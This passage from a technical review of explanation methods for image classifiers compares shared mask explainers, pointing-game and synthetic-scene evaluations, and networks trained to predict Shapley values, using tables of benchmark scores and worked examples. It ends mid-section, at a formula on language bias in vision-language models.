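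The masks contain values between 0 and 1, so the researchers converted each one into nine binary masks, using cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the nine scores. A pixel with a mask value of 0.45 is visible in four of the nine. A sharp mask hardly changes between cut-offs, but a blurry one shows most of the image at 0.1 and very little at 0.9. Averaging therefore lowers the scores of Grad-CAM and RISE, whose maps are blurry, even where they would have scored well with a single well-chosen cut-off.

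The scores come from a softmax over the twenty classes, so they sum to 100%, and a uniform prediction gives each class 5%. The last two columns of the table below show averages over the five classes and over the twenty wrong pairings.

| Source of the mask | Cat score, cat mask (%) | Cat score, dog mask (%) | All five classes, own mask (%) | All five classes, wrong mask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
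| Stalder and colleagues | 60.55 | 6.33 | 53.5 | 5.8 |
| Same architecture, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 72.62 | 59.21 | 58.7 | 41.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.74 | 8.99 | 41.7 | 6.5 |
| RISE | 49.61 | 41.89 | 46.7 | 31.2 |
| No mask | 72.78 | 72.78 | 58.2 | 58.2 |

A high score under the correct class's mask means little by itself, because the unmasked image already scores 72.78. The network with Dabkowski and Gal's loss almost matches that figure under the cat mask, but its dog mask also preserves most of the cat score. Its masks are large and extend past the edges of objects. Grad-CAM separates the classes nearly as well as Stalder and colleagues' explainer, but its score for each class under that class's own mask is lower, except for "bottle".

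The second row is weaker evidence about Dabkowski and Gal's method than it seems, because it does not test their original design, in which the network received the class as an input. Stalder and colleagues could not use that architecture with a multi-label classifier, so they trained their own architecture with Dabkowski and Gal's loss and tuned only some of its settings. The comparison suggests that one output map per class is not enough without a suitable loss.

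An explainer can also achieve these low scores mainly by returning empty masks for absent classes. Presumably most cat pictures contain no dog, so the ideal dog mask for them is empty. VGG-16 then receives a black picture, and the cat score falls to roughly 5%, as if the classifier favoured no class. Stalder and colleagues' loss encourages empty masks for absent classes by penalising the area of the non-target mask. RISE has no such training and averages random masks weighted by the dog score, so it produces a "dog" map whether or not the picture contains a dog.

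Cars and people are a more informative pair because they so often appear in the same picture. On car pictures, Stalder and colleagues' person mask left a car score of 7.11%, hardly more than the 6.7% under the bottle, cat and dog masks. If the person mask regularly spread over the car, the score should be much higher. So letting masks overlap freely in the loss does not seem to do much harm, at least for this pair. The highest score under a wrong mask was 8.90%, for people under the bottle mask, perhaps because people hold bottles.

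The table includes no methods that optimise a separate mask for each image. Stalder and colleagues left out two such methods, extremal perturbations and iGOS++, because both were too slow for the number of masks the test required.

### Overlap with object outlines

Those two methods do appear in a second experiment, which compared masks with human outlines of the objects in 210 VOC pictures and 1,000 COCO pictures. For every method, Stalder and colleagues merged the masks of the classes present in each picture. These scores therefore cannot be used to detect mixing, because swapping the "dog" and "sofa" masks leaves the merged mask unchanged. Each cell gives the percentage of correctly labelled pixels, then the intersection over union, also in per cent.

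| Source of the mask | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 74.6 / 38.0 | 73.6 / 34.2 | 69.9 / 31.6 | 65.3 / 27.4 |
| Same architecture, Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 59.6 / 39.9 | 50.8 / 36.5 | 39.2 / 31.2 | 41.4 / 30.8 |
| Extremal perturbations | 63.9 / 35.0 | 61.4 / 34.9 | 57.0 / 29.2 | 56.9 / 29.8 |
| iGOS++ | 70.2 / 24.1 | 69.2 / 24.3 | 68.7 / 20.4 | 69.6 / 21.6 |
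| Grad-CAM | 70.5 / 28.8 | 68.5 / 30.8 | 66.3 / 25.6 | 67.3 / 24.8 |
| RISE | 57.0 / 28.6 | 57.4 / 28.4 | 52.4 / 25.5 | 55.1 / 26.0 |
| Keep everything | 33.7 / 33.7 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 29.6 / 29.6 |
| Keep nothing | 66.3 / 0 | 66.3 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 | 70.4 / 0 |

Stalder and colleagues' explainer has the highest pixel accuracy of the six methods in the first three columns, but it has the highest intersection over union (IoU) only on COCO with VGG-16. The older loss gives a higher IoU in the other three columns. With ResNet-50, extremal perturbations also have a slightly higher IoU than Stalder and colleagues' explainer on VOC and a clearly higher one on COCO.

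The explainer does worst in the last column, with the ResNet-50 on COCO. It is less accurate there than iGOS++ and Grad-CAM, and its overlap is lower than that of a mask that keeps the whole picture. Stalder and colleagues found this combination the hardest to train on, although the ResNet-50 classifies COCO about as well as the VGG-16 does. On COCO, an empty mask gets more pixels right than any of the methods do with either classifier.

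They also used a version of Dabkowski and Gal's metric, which gives better (lower) scores to small masks that keep the classifier confident. iGOS++ came first in all four columns. On VOC with VGG-16, it scored −1.88, Grad-CAM −1.41 and Stalder and colleagues' explainer −1.32. The human outlines, supposedly the correct answer, came fourth with −0.98. Which method comes first therefore depends largely on the metric.

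### When the outline is the wrong answer

In one VOC photograph of a train, all the methods marked the tracks as well as the train. Most training pictures of trains show tracks, so Stalder and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to use them. If they are right, a mask that correctly includes the tracks loses points here, as in Petsiuk and colleagues' example of cars and roads.

A shared explainer's mask alone would be weak evidence for this conclusion, because the explainer trains on the same pictures as the classifier and could have learned the link between trains and tracks itself. Extremal perturbations and iGOS++ fit each mask to one picture without using other pictures of trains, so their agreement makes the classifier the more likely source of the link. Hiding the tracks and querying the classifier again would be a more direct check.

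The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion for a picture of a horse behind bars. The shared explainer's mask spread onto the bars below the horse, while Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbations and iGOS++ all concentrated on the objects. The classifier may have connected bars with horses, but an explainer error seems more likely.

Scoring masks against object outlines can also favor masks that mark too much. Stalder and colleagues, whose masks often concentrate on animals' heads, acknowledge that a correct explanation may cover the face and leave out the body. In that case, a mask of the whole animal would score higher despite being a worse explanation.

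Deletion experiments on images show the same gap between plausibility and faithfulness that DeYoung and colleagues found in text. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) removed regions from pictures and measured how far a multi-label ResNet-50's scores fell. Removing the regions that people had marked for a label lowered the scores much more than removing random regions of the same size. But masks that covered too much could lower them further, and one set of candidate masks lowered them more than another set that matched the human masks better. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) raises the same difficulty for detectors, which may use regions outside the box they draw.

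### Fitting several masks to one picture

A per-instance explainer has an easier task because its loss can include the score of just one class. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) fitted two masks to a photograph of a sundae that a vision transformer scored 47% for "ice cream" and 44% for "chocolate sauce". They changed only the target class between runs. One mask highlighted the white scoop and the other highlighted the brown sauce on top.

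This is a single example, and the masks depend partly on the rest of the picture. During fitting, a mixture of blurred and distorted copies of the photograph fills the hidden area. On ten test pictures, the masked image averaged a class probability of 0.93 with a blurred background and 0.68 with a plain grey one. In a scene with several objects, the blurred background includes the other objects.

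Several objects of the same class cause a different problem. In some of Trędowicz and colleagues' examples, the mask keeps only a few of the objects, because one is enough to preserve the prediction. They attribute this to asking for sufficient evidence rather than to a failure of localisation. Stalder and colleagues' explainer marks multiple objects in some of their examples. Its loss also requires the classifier to be undecided when it sees only the removed part of the image, and another object of the same class left there would prevent that.

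A user may want to see the alternatives separately. Byra and Skibbe obtain them by refitting their implicit network, the small network that turns a pixel's coordinates into a mask value, several times on the same picture. After the first mask, they add a penalty for overlap with everything found so far:

$$\mathcal{L}(M)=-\Phi\bigl(M\otimes I+(1-M)\otimes I'\bigr)+\lambda_r R_a(M)+\lambda_d\,\mathrm{Dice}(M,M^b)$$

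Here I is the picture, I′ a blurred copy, Φ the class probability and R_a the penalty that holds the mask to a chosen area. M^b is the sum of the earlier masks, capped at 1. The Dice term is twice the shared area divided by the total of the two areas, so two masks that each cover 10% of the picture and share half of that have a Dice score of 0.5. Byra and Skibbe set both weights to 1. Complete overlap therefore increases the loss as much as losing the entire class probability, which strongly pushes the new mask towards other parts of the picture. They then add the new mask to M^b, train another network from scratch and repeat.

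For a picture of a boat, five rounds produced masks on different parts of the boat and on the water and sky. The fifth mask covered both water and sky, which led Byra and Skibbe to suggest that the classifier may compare the two. Methods also disagreed on a boat picture used by Stalder and colleagues. Their method's mask covered part of the boat and much of the water, Grad-CAM marked only water, and iGOS++ marked mostly the boat. If a classifier can recognise a boat from either the boat itself or the water, all three maps could be partly right. A method that returns one mask per class has to choose one region or merge them.

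Byra and Skibbe also ran three rounds on 752 ImageNet pictures with detailed outlines and measured precision, the share of the mask that lies on the object. Precision fell from 0.68 in the first round to 0.42 in the second and 0.30 in the third. Some of the later masks presumably show context that the classifier uses, like the water around the boat. Others may only cover what was left after earlier rounds removed the good regions, and precision can't be used to distinguish the two cases. The first mask lay mostly on the object in 72% of the pictures, and at least one of the three masks did in 77%.

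Each fit takes about three minutes on a fast graphics card, so five masks for one picture take about 15 minutes. The penalty also applies to a single class score, so the user still has to run the procedure once for each class to separate a dog from a sofa.

### Pointing games and grids

The difficult part of the VOC pointing game contains the kind of picture that causes mixing. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) describes these as pictures in which the target object fills less than a quarter of the area and an object of a distracting class is also present. Byra and Skibbe tested a ResNet-50 on 2,230 difficult VOC pictures, again measuring precision. Their masks scored 0.44 and extremal perturbations 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. RISE scored 0.39 and Grad-CAM 0.38. On ImageNet, the two mask-fitting methods had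 scored 0.68 and 0.63. Precision should be easier to achieve on VOC because its annotations are boxes, which are looser than outlines, so the lower scores suggest that these scenes are hard for per-instance explainers too.

They used precision because the pointing game requires a single highest point, which a mask often lacks. Ties can also inflate a method's score. LIME gives every pixel in an image region the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels may share the maximum. One common implementation of the pointing game counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) instead drew one of the tied pixels at random, and most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP disappeared.

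A grid pointing game avoids object outlines by building the scene from whole photographs. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four pictures of different classes, each of which the classifier recognised with at least 99% confidence, into a two-by-two grid. For the class in cell i, the score is

$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in x_i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p\in x_j}A^+(p)}$$

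where A⁺(p) is the positive attribution at pixel p and x_i is the picture in cell i. A map that puts everything in the right cell scores 1, and an even spread scores 0.25. *How to Probe* (2025) uses three-by-three grids, where an even spread scores 0.11.

The classifier may use cells of the grid other than the right one. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two cells showed different breeds of dog, and the features of one raised the classifier's score for the other. In that case, a map that marks both dogs accurately reflects what the classifier used, but it loses points for marking the wrong cell.

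They therefore built a stricter version, DiFull, in which each cell passes through the network separately and has its own output, so nothing in one cell can affect the score of another. They also put the same class in two opposite corners, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole picture, so it marked both copies, although only one could have influenced the score. RISE did poorly on both kinds of grid, since a random mask that reveals the right cell also reveals parts of the others. Gradient methods were almost perfect on DiFull, where the gradient from a disconnected cell is zero, but did poorly on ordinary grids when applied to the input pixels.

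Rao and colleagues did not test a learned explainer. A shared masking network would probably mark both copies, as Grad-CAM did, because it receives the picture but no information about which cell feeds which output. On ordinary grids, a network trained on single photographs would have a different disadvantage, because it has never processed a grid. A mask fitted directly to the grid avoids this problem because it needs no training data.

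### Scenes with known answers

Synthetic scenes let the designer decide which pixels matter. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each scene has two reference masks, one for the sphere alone and one for all the objects. A mask that ignores class could match the all-objects mask perfectly but would fail on the sphere mask. Comparing the two scores therefore reveals when an explanation mixes the relevant object with the others, which merged outlines hide.

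*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. These backgrounds do not predict the class, so attribution on them is an error. In a photograph of a train, by contrast, the tracks can help predict the class, so attribution on them cannot be assumed to be an error. The survey part of *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a design that pastes COCO objects onto photographs of places and gives each picture an object label and a scene label. The evidence for the object label should then lie on the pasted object, and the evidence for the scene label should lie in the background.

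Although these designs control the data, *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that a trained network may not use the features its designer intended. For example, a network can tell squares from circles by their corners, and a reference mask of the whole square would then be too large.

There appear to be no published results on such scenes for a post-hoc shared explainer like Stalder and colleagues'. The nearest evidence comes from chest X-rays, which can show several findings at once. In *Attri-Net*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that takes an X-ray and a code for one disease and returns a map of the changes that would make the image look free of that disease. A simple linear classifier then makes the diagnosis from this map alone. The generator is therefore part of the model rather than an explainer of a frozen one, but like a shared explainer it uses one set of parameters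 for all patients and diseases. Sun and colleagues first considered having the generator output maps for all diseases at once, as Stalder and colleagues' explainer does for classes, but found the maps inadequate in preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

They scored the maps on class sensitivity and disease sensitivity. To measure class sensitivity, they arranged the maps of one patient with a disease and three without it in a grid and calculated the share of attribution that fell in the map of the patient with the disease, where chance is 0.25. Disease sensitivity is the share of attribution inside the area that experts marked.

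| Method | Class sensitivity, CheXpert | Class sensitivity, ChestX-ray8 | Disease sensitivity, CheXpert | Disease sensitivity, ChestX-ray8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attri-Net | 0.684 | 0.951 | 0.207 | 0.158 |
| Attri-Net, trained with some expert annotations | 0.622 | 0.965 | 0.400 | 0.327 |
| SHAP | 0.351 | 0.434 | 0.219 | 0.278 |
| LIME | 0.254 | 0.229 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0.192 | 0.125 |

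Attri-Net scores far higher than the other methods on the grid, but without annotations it locates disease less accurately than SHAP on both datasets. The comparison also mixes differences between models with differences between explanation methods, since SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM explain a separate ResNet-50.

Sun and colleagues' experiments with different training losses help to explain the gap between the two measures. On ChestX-ray8, adding a penalty on map size, twice as heavy when the disease is absent, raised class sensitivity from 0.665 to 0.954 but lowered disease sensitivity from 0.211 to 0.178. The penalty mainly trained the generator to return an almost empty map for healthy patients, much as Stalder and colleagues' area term empties the masks of absent classes, and did not help it find the disease in patients who had it.

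## Networks trained to predict Shapley values

Shapley values are defined independently of any explainer, so a researcher can measure how far a network's predictions are from the correct values. Most of the shared explainers described so far cannot be checked this way, because they output masks and only the training loss defines a good mask. Shapley values also avoid the hindsight bias in the counting task, but computing them separately for each input is slow.

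### From one regression to a shared network

KernelSHAP computes the Shapley values of one input as the coefficients of a weighted regression over feature subsets. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) keeps the regression but replaces its coefficients with the output of a network.

Let v_xy(S) be the score of class y for input x when only the features in S are visible. Rescaled to sum to one, KernelSHAP's weights become a probability p(S) of drawing each subset, and the weighted sum of squared errors becomes an average over random subsets. Averaging over the training inputs and classes as well gives the loss for a network φ with weights θ:

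$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\Bigl[\bigl(v_{xy}(S)-v_{xy}(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Training does not require known Shapley values. Each step samples some inputs, classes and subsets, runs the model on the masked inputs, and adjusts θ to reduce the squared errors.

The exact Shapley values minimise this loss only among attributions with the right total, which is the score of the full input minus the score of the empty one. KernelSHAP imposes this total as a constraint on the regression. FastSHAP corrects the network's output instead, by spreading any shortfall or excess evenly over the d features:

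$$\phi_i\leftarrow\phi_i+\frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v_{xy}(\text{all})-v_{xy}(\emptyset)-\textstyle\sum_{j}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

In the two-patch image, the "dog" score was 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with A, 0.3 with B and 0.9 with both, so the attributions must sum to 0.8. Suppose the network returns 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Their sum is 0.2 too high, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from each, giving 0.6 and 0.2. The subsets {A} and {B} are equally likely, so the loss is half of (0.4 − 0.6)² + (0.2 − 0.2)², or 0.02. The Shapley values, 0.5 and 0.3, have a loss of 0.01, and no other pair that sums to 0.8 does better. Their loss is not zero because part of the score appears only when both patches are visible, and separate attributions for A and B cannot reproduce that.

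On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy of *FastSHAP*. The SHAP software uses slightly more than that by default, so someone who can wait for the default run would probably get slightly more accurate values from KernelSHAP on similar datasets.

### A surrogate for missing features

The loss needs scores for incomplete inputs, which most classifiers handle badly. FastSHAP therefore trains a surrogate g, with weights β, to predict the original model's output f(x) from a random part of the input:

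$$\min_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x)\,\|\,g(x_S;\beta)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

D_KL measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The ideal surrogate returns the average of the original model's predictions over all inputs that share the visible part. For example, if the model gives a "dog" score of 0.9 to half the pictures containing a patch of fur and 0.3 to the other half, the surrogate returns 0.6 for the patch alone.

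Like REAL-X's predictor, the surrogate learns only from random masks, so it cannot pick up a label code from the explainer.

However, Shapley values computed with the surrogate can give credit to features that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier recognises polar bears only by the snow, and the training pictures never show one without the other. Its score is 1 when there is snow, and its average over all pictures is 0.1. If only the bear is visible, a good surrogate returns 1, because in the training pictures a bear always comes with snow. Snow alone also gives 1, so the snow and the bear each get a Shapley value of 0.45. If the researcher instead filled the hidden area with patches from random other pictures, the bear alone would score 0.1, and the Shapley values would be 0.9 for the snow and 0 for the bear. The surrogate's Shapley values would therefore mislead a user who wants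 to know whether the classifier uses the bear, even if the explainer predicts them perfectly.

### Shapley values for vision transformers

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) extended the approach to images of 196 patches. Their method, ViT Shapley, hides a patch by setting the attention scores that point to it to a very large negative number in every layer, so no other patch can draw information from it. Without fine-tuning, the transformers they tested gave reasonable predictions with up to a quarter of the patches hidden, but hiding more moved the predictions away from those for the full image. Fine-tuning on images with random patches hidden largely corrected this. Replacing the hidden patches with zeros worked equally well after the same fine-tuning.

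The explainer starts as a copy of the fine-tuned classifier. Covert and colleagues replace the classification layer with an attention block and three fully connected layers, which return one value per patch and class. For each training image, they draw 32 subsets of patches, pairing each subset with its complement to reduce noise. Training on two GPUs took about 19 hours for ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images, and 60 hours for MURA, a larger set of bone and joint X-rays labelled normal or abnormal.

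The table gives the areas under the insertion curve (higher is better) and the deletion curve (lower is better). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through the network layer by layer. The last column averages over the nine ImageNette classes other than the picture's label.

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion | Other classes, insertion |
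|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 | 0.093 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 | 0.023 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 | 0.004 |
| Plain gradient | 0.950 | 0.808 | 0.890 | 0.537 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 0.021 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 | 0.005 |

The methods score similarly on ImageNette insertion because the objects are so large that even a random order scores 0.951. Their deletion scores differ much more. The last column is further evidence that ViT Shapley is class-specific, since the other methods often produce similar maps for every class.

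The comparison favours ViT Shapley in that Covert and colleagues computed the curves with the same fine-tuned, attention-masked classifier that had supplied the explainer's training scores, whereas RISE hid patches by setting their pixels to zero. This difference may explain part of the gap. To check whether the results depended on the classifier, they repeated the removal test with a separately trained evaluator, much like EVAL-X, and ViT Shapley still did best. When they used a retrained classifier, as in ROAR, several other methods did better at removing important patches. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed region, which can reveal the object to the retrained classifier. When they retrained without giving the network each patch's position, ViT Shapley again did best when few patches were removed.

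### How the loss limits the error

Low loss would be little comfort if it were compatible with badly wrong Shapley values. Covert and colleagues proved that it is not. If L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values φ* and the network's attributions have the correct total, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|\phi-\phi^*\|_2\bigr]\le\sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta)-\mathcal{L}^*\bigr)}$$

where H_{d−1} = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d−1). The proof uses the fact that the loss for each input is a quadratic bowl with a single lowest point. H_{d−1} limits how flat the bowl can be, and the flatter it is, the further an attribution can be from the lowest point without much increase in loss.

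In the two-patch example, the network's corrected output had a loss of 0.02 and the Shapley values had a loss of 0.01. H₁ is 1, so the bound is √0.02, or 0.14. The actual distance between (0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.3) is also 0.14, so the bound is exact here. For 196 patches, H₁₉₅ is about 5.85, and the same gap in loss allows an error of 0.34. This error is large because the attributions for a class sum to at most 1, so the guarantee is useful only if training brings the loss very close to L*.

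Covert and colleagues do not recommend using the bound to measure accuracy, because L* is usually unknown. They use the validation loss to choose between explainers. Fine-tuning the whole classifier gave a test loss only 0.5% lower than training a transformer from scratch. This could still be an important improvement, because an unknown part of the loss is L*, which no explainer can remove.

KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 evaluations per image to match ViT Shapley's accuracy, far more than the 1,200 to 2,000 it needed on tabular data. Having 196 image patches makes the problem harder for both methods, but KernelSHAP starts again with each image, while ViT Shapley's network can use what it has learned from other images.

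### Learning the prediction distribution

In *Salvage*, Naouar, Raum and colleagues (2025) object to two parts of ViT Shapley's training. The squared error treats probabilities as unbounded numbers, so the fitted sums can fall below 0 or exceed 1. The random subsets can also be uninformative. For example, when an object fills the picture, almost any random half of the patches leaves the class probability high, so the explainer rarely receives examples of what lowers it.

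Salvage's explainer gives each patch one value for when it is visible, φ⁺, and another for when it is hidden, φ⁻. Together they predict the classifier's output for any subset:

$$u(S)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i^{+}+\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i^{-}\Bigr)$$

Here σ is a sigmoid for two classes or a softmax for more, so u(S) is a valid set of probabilities. Training minimises the difference between u(S) and the classifier's prediction, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The attribution of patch i is φᵢ⁺ − φᵢ⁻.

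Salvage's attributions are estimates of Shapley values only in a loose sense, although Naouar and colleagues present them as such. The sum inside σ equals a constant (the total of all the φ⁻ values) plus the attributions of the visible patches. Salvage therefore fits an additive model on the log-odds scale, not the probability scale. Its attributions may differ from the Shapley values of the class probability, and ViT Shapley's error bound does not apply to them.

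Naouar and colleagues draw the subset size uniformly and then choose patches in proportion to their current attributions, to obtain more informative masks. For example, three patches with attributions of 0, 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0, 0.25 and 0.75 of being drawn first. Half of the masks keep the chosen patches and the other half hide them, so the explainer trains on a balanced mix of confident and unconfident predictions.

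The main measure, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the area under the probability curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. A second version, R-SRG, draws patches at random in proportion to their scores, so the sizes of the scores matter as well as their order. Higher is better for both measures. The Pet dataset contains 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and WBC contains white blood cells.

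| Dataset | SRG, Salvage | SRG, ViT Shapley | SRG, RISE | R-SRG, Salvage | R-SRG, ViT Shapley | R-SRG, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | 68.5 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 26.3 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| ImageNette | 51.3 | 40.3 | 22.9 | 14.9 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| MURA | 68.6 | 65.3 | 56.5 | 25.3 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| WBC | 69.7 | 57.4 | 20.7 | 22.6 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

Salvage leads in every comparison, mostly because removing its top patches lowers the prediction faster. The SRG results are stronger evidence than the R-SRG results, because R-SRG draws its masks the same way as Salvage's training, which gives Salvage an advantage.

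Naouar and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, measuring the results with R-SRG. Without the new sampling, predicting distributions beat the squared error on three datasets but did slightly worse on MURA. Adding the sampling clearly helped on MURA and ImageNette, but it raised R-SRG by only 0.68 points on WBC and 0.26 on Pet.

With all patches visible, u(S) is a prediction for the whole picture, so the explainer can also work as a classifier. On ImageNette it classified 98.9% of test pictures correctly, compared with 99.7% for the original classifier. The sum of ViT Shapley's attributions identified the correct class for only 0.05%, presumably because Naouar and colleagues used the sum before ViT Shapley's correction, which replaces the network's total with the right one. Because of this correction, the network is never trained to get the total right itself.

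### Training on cheap, noisy estimates

FastSHAP, ViT Shapley and Salvage all use special losses and query the model on new masks throughout training. The method in *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert et al., 2024) is simpler. It computes a rough estimate of the Shapley values for each training input and trains a network to predict these estimates by ordinary regression. Earlier work of this kind had used exact or high-quality values as training labels, which take a lot of computation to produce.

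The method works if the errors in the labels average out. Let L be the network's mean squared distance from the true values and L̃ its distance from the noisy labels. The label error has two parts. The bias B is the squared distance between the average label for an input and the true value, and the variance N measures how far individual labels scatter around their average. Covert and colleagues proved that

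$$\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}-\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2\le\mathcal{L}\le\Bigl(\sqrt{\tilde{\mathcal{L}}-N}+\sqrt{B}\Bigr)^2$$

If the labels are unbiased, both sides reduce to L = L̃ − N. The noise then adds a constant to the training loss without changing where the minimum is, so a network that reaches the minimum returns the true Shapley values. If the labels are biased, even a network that fits them as well as possible has an error of B.

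The two-patch image illustrates both kinds of estimator. Adding the patches in a single random order gives the label (0.4, 0.4) if patch A comes first and (0.6, 0.2) if patch B does. Each label has a squared error of 0.02, but they average to the Shapley values, (0.5, 0.3), so the bias term B is 0 and the noise term N is 0.02. Blanking one patch at a time always gives (0.6, 0.4), which has the same squared error, but now the bias term is 0.02 and the noise term is 0. A network trained on the random-order labels moves towards the Shapley values as it receives more labels for similar images, whereas one trained on the blanking labels learns (0.6, 0.4), and more labels don't correct it. Its training loss can reach zero despite the error, so the loss can't be used to detect it.

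Variance in the labels slows learning. For a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess loss that grows with the label variance and is inversely proportional to the number of steps. When noise dominates this bound, doubling the variance means about twice as many steps are needed to reach the same bound. They expect neural networks to behave similarly but prove the result only for the linear case, and they note that extreme noise could make training fail.

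Covert and colleagues tested the theory by including a biased estimator in their experiments. Sampling random feature orders is unbiased, and KernelSHAP's bias shrinks as it samples more subsets. SGD-Shapley, which solves the same regression as KernelSHAP by projected gradient descent, is substantially biased, so the theory predicts that a network trained on its output will learn the wrong function. The researchers report that training works when the labels are unbiased, as predicted. The approach also worked for LIME and for Banzhaf values, which resemble Shapley values but weight all subsets equally.

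### Text classification

*Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) used the more computationally intensive method of training on Shapley values estimated from many model evaluations. The aim was to make explanations more stable as well as faster. A sampled estimate can rank the words in the same text differently when the random seed changes, and on the two datasets tested (Yelp reviews and MNLI, a set of sentence pairs) estimates were less stable for longer texts. The trained network returns the same values every time and is up to 60 times faster than the traditional methods. However, repeating a run no longer reveals uncertainty, because the network repeats any error it makes on a text.

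*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, shows that the network learned efficiently even with 10% of the training data. The network was more faithful to the classifier than KernelSHAP with 200 samples, but less faithful than the methods that need more computation. Unlike ViT Shapley on images, it did not match a long KernelSHAP run.

### Inputs without a fixed set of features

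FastSHAP assumes that every input has the same features, such as 13 columns or 196 patches. This assumption often fails for physical simulations. A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example from the current temperature at every point of a plate to the temperature a minute later. It accepts measurements on any grid. With a finer grid, the credit measured by Shapley values is divided among more points, and if the points move between inputs, an explainer has no fixed list of features to score.

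Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, therefore attribute the output to regions of space rather than to grid points. They use the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to infinitely many players. It works like a density, so adding it up over a region gives that region's attribution. If a function f gives the change in output when parts of the input are faded in to any degree between 0 and 1, the attribution of part i is

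$$\int_0^1 \partial_i f(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

which fades in all parts together and records how much part i contributes at each moment. Suppose fading in patch A to degree a and patch B to degree b raises the "dog" score by 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2ab. Patch A's attribution is then the average of 0.4 + 0.2t as t goes from 0 to 1, which is 0.5, and patch B's is 0.3. These match the ordinary Shapley values.

Stiller and colleagues train the explainer with FastSHAP's loss but make it a neural operator, like the model it explains, so it also accepts any grid. On a heat-flow problem, a single trained explainer produced maps on 8-by-8 and 16-by-16 grids, both comparable to separately computed Shapley estimates. Their theory requires the explained operator to have smooth activation functions, but the method also worked with others in their experiments. The attributions explain the trained operator rather than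 the physical system, so they reflect any errors in the physics it has learned.

### One explainer to compare definitions

The polar-bear example had two sets of Shapley values for one classifier because the hidden features were filled in differently. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of Shapley values that differ in how they fill in hidden features. Some use a fixed value such as zero or the mean, and others draw values from the data, with or without regard to the visible features. Existing software often pairs each definition with its own approximation method, so differences in the results can come from either. To isolate the effect of the definition, the researchers train the same kind of shared explainer with the same loss each time and change only how it fills in hidden features.

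The explainers were checked against long KernelSHAP runs for each definition. For the zero baseline, the explainer and KernelSHAP ranked the same feature highest in about 90% of cases. The approximation is good but not perfect, so small differences between definitions could come from errors in the network.

The study covered four public datasets on financial and health risks and a proprietary fraud dataset. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No definition was best on every automatic measure, and scores for sparsity and faithfulness poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how useful it was for their decisions. Explanations made the participants more confident, but none of the definitions made them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues regard this as a risk of automation bias, in which people trust a system more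 than its performance justifies. The attributions may still have been accurate, since a correct account of a model's reasons may not help a person judge the case.

### Measuring language bias in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and may answer "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, use Shapley values to measure how much each part of the input pulls the model towards the answer it would give from the text alone. They score a subset S of question tokens and image regions by

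$$v(S)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_{\emptyset})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}}\,\|\,p_S)$$

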